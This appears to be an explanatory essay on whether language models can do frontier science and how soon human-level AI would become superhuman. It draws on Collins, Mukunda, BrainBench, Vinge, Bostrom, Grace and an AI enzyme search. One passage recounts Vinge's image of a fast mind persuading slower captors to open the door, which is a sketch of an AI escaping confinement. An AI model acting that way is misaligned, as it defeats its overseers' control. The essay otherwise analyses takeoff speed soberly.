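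In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that success in mathematics won't carry over to frontier science. He distinguishes closed domains, where everyone agrees on the objects and rules, from sciences in which researchers are still deciding what to look for and what counts as a result. In his view, scientists settle these questions together, inventing new language as they do, and a model outside their community can't take part. In reply to the 1980s claim that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, he says that BACON received data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the pattern from the noise.

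Collins's distinction explains why a series of mathematical proofs doesn't show that models could have done Kepler's work. But it still leaves a lot for models to discover, since Collins counts molecular biology as mostly closed, and Swanson's link also used terms that doctors already agreed on. Collins's claim about language is less persuasive. Lederman and Mahowald described models that invent something, name it and keep using the name, and the Unique Games proof introduced a new kind of code. Collins could reply that a new term isn't part of scientists' language until they adopt it. That may be true, but they could adopt a useful term that a model invented.

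*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Gautam Mukunda, 2026) makes a more practical objection. Models have succeeded in mathematics, programming and weather forecasting because these fields supply plenty of data and quick, clear feedback. Developing a cancer treatment, however, requires experiments on living things, which can take years. Mukunda compares this with building the atomic bomb. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4 percent of the project's cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent.

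The effect is easy to calculate. If a share f of a project's time goes on thinking, and a model makes the thinking s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Suppose developing a drug takes two years of deciding what to test and eight years of testing. Even if a model made the decisions instantly, development would still take eight years instead of ten, which is only 1.25 times as fast.

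However, this assumes the model chooses the same experiments people would. Mukunda accepts that intelligence might improve the success rate. If one test in ten succeeds, researchers need ten tests on average to find a treatment that works. If better choices raised the rate to three in ten, they would need between three and four. Wide knowledge could therefore save much more time by avoiding bad experiments than by speeding up the thinking, if models can predict which experiments will work.

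### Predicting results

Models are good at recognizing real results in neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced a test called BrainBench. Each question shows two versions of a paper's abstract, one real and one with the findings changed, and asks which is real. The models averaged 81 percent and the neuroscientists 63 percent, where guessing would score 50. Experts in the top fifth for self-rated knowledge of the topic scored only 66 percent.

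The models chose the version whose words they found less surprising, as measured by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens, so a lower perplexity means a less surprising text. The models generated no reasoning tokens and did no searching, so BrainBench isolates the effect of training text much better than the mathematical proofs do. It suggests that reading thousands of papers teaches a model how experiments tend to turn out. The models did much worse without the background and methods, so they weren't only noticing odd wording in the findings.

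Choosing between two abstracts is much easier than deciding which experiment to run, because somebody has already thought of the experiment and written down a plausible result. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several harder kinds of prediction in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and tested each of six models on advances made public after its training data ended.

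| What GPT-5.4 had to predict | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four approaches would work | 79% right | 25% by guessing |
| Whether an advance would happen | 49% right | 57% by always answering "no" |
| A workable method, in its own words | 5.0 out of 10 | – |
| When the advance would become public | 9.5 months too late on average | – |

GPT-5.4 did best when it was shown the right approach. Its own proposals were often technically plausible but rarely resembled what the scientists had done, scoring 3.3 out of 10 for similarity. No model did much better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. One question was about drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine. GPT-5.4 rated it unlikely that researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of these drugs strengthened pain relief in mice without further effects on breathing, but they did.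 It then predicted that an altered version of the finding would be true, and that version turned out to be false.

To see whether the models simply lacked information, Wu and colleagues let them search the web for material published before the cutoff. This improved their forecasts, so some of the errors came from missing or unused knowledge, but large errors remained. The models were also much too confident.

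The yes-or-no questions are harsh, because they often depend on a small detail that an expert might also get wrong. All six models are also older than the ones that produced the proofs of late 2026, and those newer models may forecast much better. But a laboratory choosing its next two-year experiment doesn't get a list of four approaches that includes the right one, so the scores for proposing a method and judging whether it will work matter more for that choice than the 79 percent.

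## What breadth and speed would add to human-level competence

Current models still do some work worse than a competent person, such as turning a research idea into an experiment that someone could run. Suppose that developers remove these weaknesses until a model is at least as good as a person at every cognitive task. It would still be nothing like an ordinary person, because it would presumably recall facts from every profession and write about thirty times as fast as people speak, and its owner could run a thousand copies. Some people therefore expect that there will never be a period of merely human-level AI. Their argument runs:

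1. Language models already lead people in breadth of knowledge and speed, and people can't be copied at all.
2. The models will keep these leads while their weak abilities improve.
3. The leads multiply competence, so a competent system that has them can do far more than a competent person.
4. So the first AI with human-level competence everywhere will already be superhuman.

### Vinge's dog

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made an early version of this argument at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he saw little doubt that if a machine could match people, someone could build a more intelligent one "shortly thereafter".

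Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human one that merely runs faster. Such a mind could still be formidable, because someone locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly would have years to come up with advice that led them to open the door. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run very fast would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

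Extra time can't give the dog the ability it lacks. Today's models sometimes have the same problem. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score barely improved at its maximum reasoning setting.

The multiplication argument assumes a machine that already has human abilities, so the dog example doesn't refute it. The example does suggest a limit on the conclusion, though. A fast human-level mind would reach human insights sooner, but speed alone might never give it insights that are beyond people. That limit could be very distant, since nobody knows what one person could work out in a thousand years of clear thinking.

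### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms in a 2014 book. *Superintelligence 5*, researcher Katja Grace's guide for a reading group on the book, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, much as people can do tasks that other animals can't. Grace compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones.

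A language model's speed fits the first form and its copies fit the second, but speed and copies help with different work. Grace gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

Breadth is harder to classify. Grace notes that a group can sometimes outdo one fast thinker because its members know different things. A single model with wide knowledge has some of that advantage. Breadth still isn't quality in Bostrom's sense, because a panel of specialists could supply the same knowledge.

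Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast mind, for instance, could use its extra time to design a better one. So a system that is superhuman only in speed might soon lead to one that is superhuman in other ways.

### From many superhuman skills to a superhuman system

In 2014, Grace also told the reading group that a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them. AI Impacts (2014), a reference page that quotes the remark, concludes that the first human-level system is likely to be superhuman. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) explains that if skills improve at different rates, some will be far past human level by the time the last one reaches it. For example, a human-level AI built in 2015 would have been far better than people at arithmetic.

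That much is nearly certain, but it doesn't show that the system as a whole would be superhuman in an important way. A person with a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and human-level at everything else, and nobody regards the combination as a superintelligence. The argument holds only if the advantages in breadth and speed also make the system better at other work.

Breadth does seem to add to human-level competence. In the earlier example of an injury at work, a lone expert had a 1.8 percent chance of getting all three fields right. If the invented model became as accurate as a specialist in each field, its chance would rise to 51.2 percent, the same as the panel's. It would then be about 28 times as likely as the lone expert to give good advice on the whole problem, without being better than a specialist in any one field.

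Speed can also let a competent model do more work in the same time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that protein engineers have historically needed months to design a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target. Claude models worked on several targets in a single 48-hour session.

### Whether models would keep their leads

A model may have to give up speed to become competent, because reasoning for longer improves its answers but delays them. If the last human skills that models learn require very long reasoning, the first AI with every human skill could be slower than a person at those last ones. Vinge considered something similar in 1993, an artificial mind that ran on weak hardware and was "literally slow", but thought it far-fetched.

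Breadth can also reduce speed, since larger models usually write more slowly. These slowdowns may not last, because faster chips and models that need fewer reasoning tokens have already begun to reduce them. A slow first version of human-level AI would probably become fast within a few years, but those years would still be a gap of the kind that the argument rules out.

Running costs limit how many copies of an AI system can operate. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can do what a person does at any price from AI that can do it for a person's wage. A system that cost ten billion dollars a year to run could be human-level in every skill, but even a very rich company could afford only a few copies. Such a system might matter a great deal for security while having very little effect on the labor market.

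Today's models cost far less than that for ordinary work. Kryukov and Petrov's programming runs cost about $1.20 each. Harder work can cost much more, partly because of the other software it requires. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports a budget of up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the specialized protein-design programs that Claude used in a 48-hour run. Using the full budget would take about 260 chips running continuously, and a thousand copies with the same budget would need about 260,000.

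More copies may also produce less than we would expect. In a comment under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. On that estimate, the extra scientists added almost nothing to the total. The reader blamed the scientific community's inability to absorb its members' work, while others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries.

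The estimate is rough, and it depends on lists of famous advances, which may leave out much of modern science. If the reader's explanation is right, copies of a model might do better than people, since each could read everything the others wrote. If people have already made the easier discoveries, copies would face the same difficulty.

### Work that nobody can hurry

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made much the same objection as Mukunda, that slower processes soon hold back faster thinking, according to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's next guide. Suppose that a project takes 100 days. A model can do 80 days of the work 50 times as fast, but the other 20 days go on growing cells, waiting for permits or collecting a season's data:

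100 ÷ (80 ÷ 50 + 20) = 100 ÷ 21.6 ≈ 4.6

If a model does 80 days of a 100-day project 50 times as fast but cannot speed up the other 20 days, the whole project runs 4.6 times as fast. Making the model another ten times faster would raise that figure only to 5.0, while halving the 20 slow days would raise it to 8.6.

Some steps are slow only because their designers expected people to do them. Anthropic's *agents in biology* recounts how Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had a model write a small web app and then spent a week clicking through websites to set up logins, payments and hosting. An AI agent could do much of that in minutes if the companies offered a suitable interface. But a better interface in a laboratory won't make cells grow faster. The 20 percent can therefore shrink, but in many kinds of work it won't fall to zero.

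### The enzyme search

In September 2026, Anthropic published an example of what many fast copies of a model can do. Its biologists asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains that ordinary software can sort huge DNA databases but looks only for features that someone has specified in advance. An expert can notice something odd in a sequence but can't read billions of them. If a model can notice some of the same oddities, many copies of it can read the sequences that experts don't have time for.

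*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which one agent planned and did each task, another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They found about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent noticed a repeating pattern while reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system from which scientists developed a gene-editing tool.

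About 950 agents worked on this over 21 hours. If all of them had worked the whole time, the total would be:

950 × 21 = 19,950 agent-hours

At 2,000 hours a year, that is about ten years of work for one person. This is an upper limit, because many agents started only when others opened new tasks. The search used 215.6 million tokens. A model writing 50 tokens a second would produce that many in only about 1,200 hours, or seven months of working time. Even that estimate may be too high, since some of the tokens were probably text that the agents read.

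Agent-hours are also a poor measure of how long a person would have needed. According to the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, Anthropic says such searches could reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours. So the search may have replaced ten years of human work or only a few weeks, depending on how the work is counted. Anthropic's estimate is the most relevant of these because it concerns the result, but the company has an interest in the answer, and nobody timed an expert on the same search.

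The project's bottleneck is laboratory work. Human scientists did that work and confirmed that the phage (a virus that infects bacteria) turns the repeats into a set of short RNAs, but Constantin reports that they had not yet shown that the enzyme was active. Nobody knows what the system does. Suppose that finding out takes two years, including two months for an expert to do the search. Doing the search in a day would shorten the project by only about 8 percent.

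That calculation undervalues the agents in one respect, because copies can make a search worth trying as well as quicker. Without them, a laboratory might never have started the project, since it would have had to pay an expert to read so much DNA by eye.

### Who found the enzyme system?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished work describes the same patterns. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he used Claude extensively and kept drafts of his dissertation in a private account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more likely that earlier knowledge and human guidance played a larger part than "autonomous discovery" implies. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports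 that Anthropic has said it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' contribution as "only high-level direction". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thinks that such AI systems do tedious work very well when specialists direct them. He pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are experienced molecular biologists. The agents searched without human input, so any expert guidance must have come before the search, in choosing the enzymes and database and setting up the agents, or afterward, in choosing which of the 19 reports to pursue.

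If Mestre is right, the search repeated part of his doctoral research. That would make it less original, but it was still fast, taking a day rather than the length of a doctorate. His research would also provide a human comparison, though only a rough one because he had Claude's help. Outsiders can't check whether he is right until he publishes.

### Dating AGI and superintelligence separately

Many forecasts give one date for AGI and a later one for superintelligence. How long the gap between them can be depends partly on the definition of AGI. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines full AGI as matching top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and treats it as equivalent to superhuman general-purpose AI. That definition leaves almost no gap to forecast. If AGI only has to match the median person, the gap could be long, and some of today's models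 may already be near its start.

AI Impacts considers a looser standard, under which a human-level machine need only be competitive with a person overall, even if it is superhuman at some skills and lacks others. This standard may be too loose, since a microscope might meet it if a company would pay more for one than for an employee.

People who expect a short gap do so mainly because AI could speed up AI research. A human-level AI researcher that its owner can copy and run quickly could help build its successor, and most of that work takes place on computers. How much this shortens the gap depends on how much of the research can't be sped up. The table shows how long ten years of progress at the ordinary rate would take if the rest of the research ran 50 times faster.

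| Share of the research that speeds up | Speed of the whole | Time for ten years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 5.1 years |
| 80% | 4.6 times | 2.2 years |
| 95% | 14.5 times | 8 months |
| 99% | 33.6 times | 4 months |

Two people can agree about how fast a model thinks and still disagree about whether the gap will last months or years. Large training runs and experiments take computing time however fast the researcher thinks, so 99 percent looks too high for the share of research that faster thinking would speed up. The remaining share might shrink as the models' judgment improved, because choosing better experiments could reduce the number needed. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* allowed for both a "soft takeoff" lasting years and a "hard takeoff" over a very short time.

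People who expect a long gap can also point out that the step from ordinary to exceptional ability may be large. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found that the similar size of people's brains doesn't straightforwardly imply that a machine would pass quickly from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's. Chess programs took 30 years to go from beating an amateur in a tournament, in 1967, to beating the world champion in a match, in 1997.

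Mathematics is a more recent precedent, and it suggests the opposite. In early 2025, Patel could still ask why models had made no discoveries. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had supplied the main ideas for the new minimum spanning tree algorithm. But software can check proofs, so progress may be slower in skills such as research judgment, which developers can't check this way.

An AI that is at least human-level at everything would very likely be a speed or collective superintelligence almost immediately, if it is cheap enough to run in many copies, but it might not be a quality superintelligence for years. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive five years after AGI could be reasonable if it refers to quality, but it would be a poor guide to when thousands of fast, competent copies will be available.

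AGI may also arrive too late to serve as a warning. Grace cautioned that predictions about human-level machines may come true before any machine technically qualifies as one. If a model surpassed people at AI research but couldn't judge whether a chart was too cluttered, it would fail a strict test for AGI while already speeding up the development of its successors.
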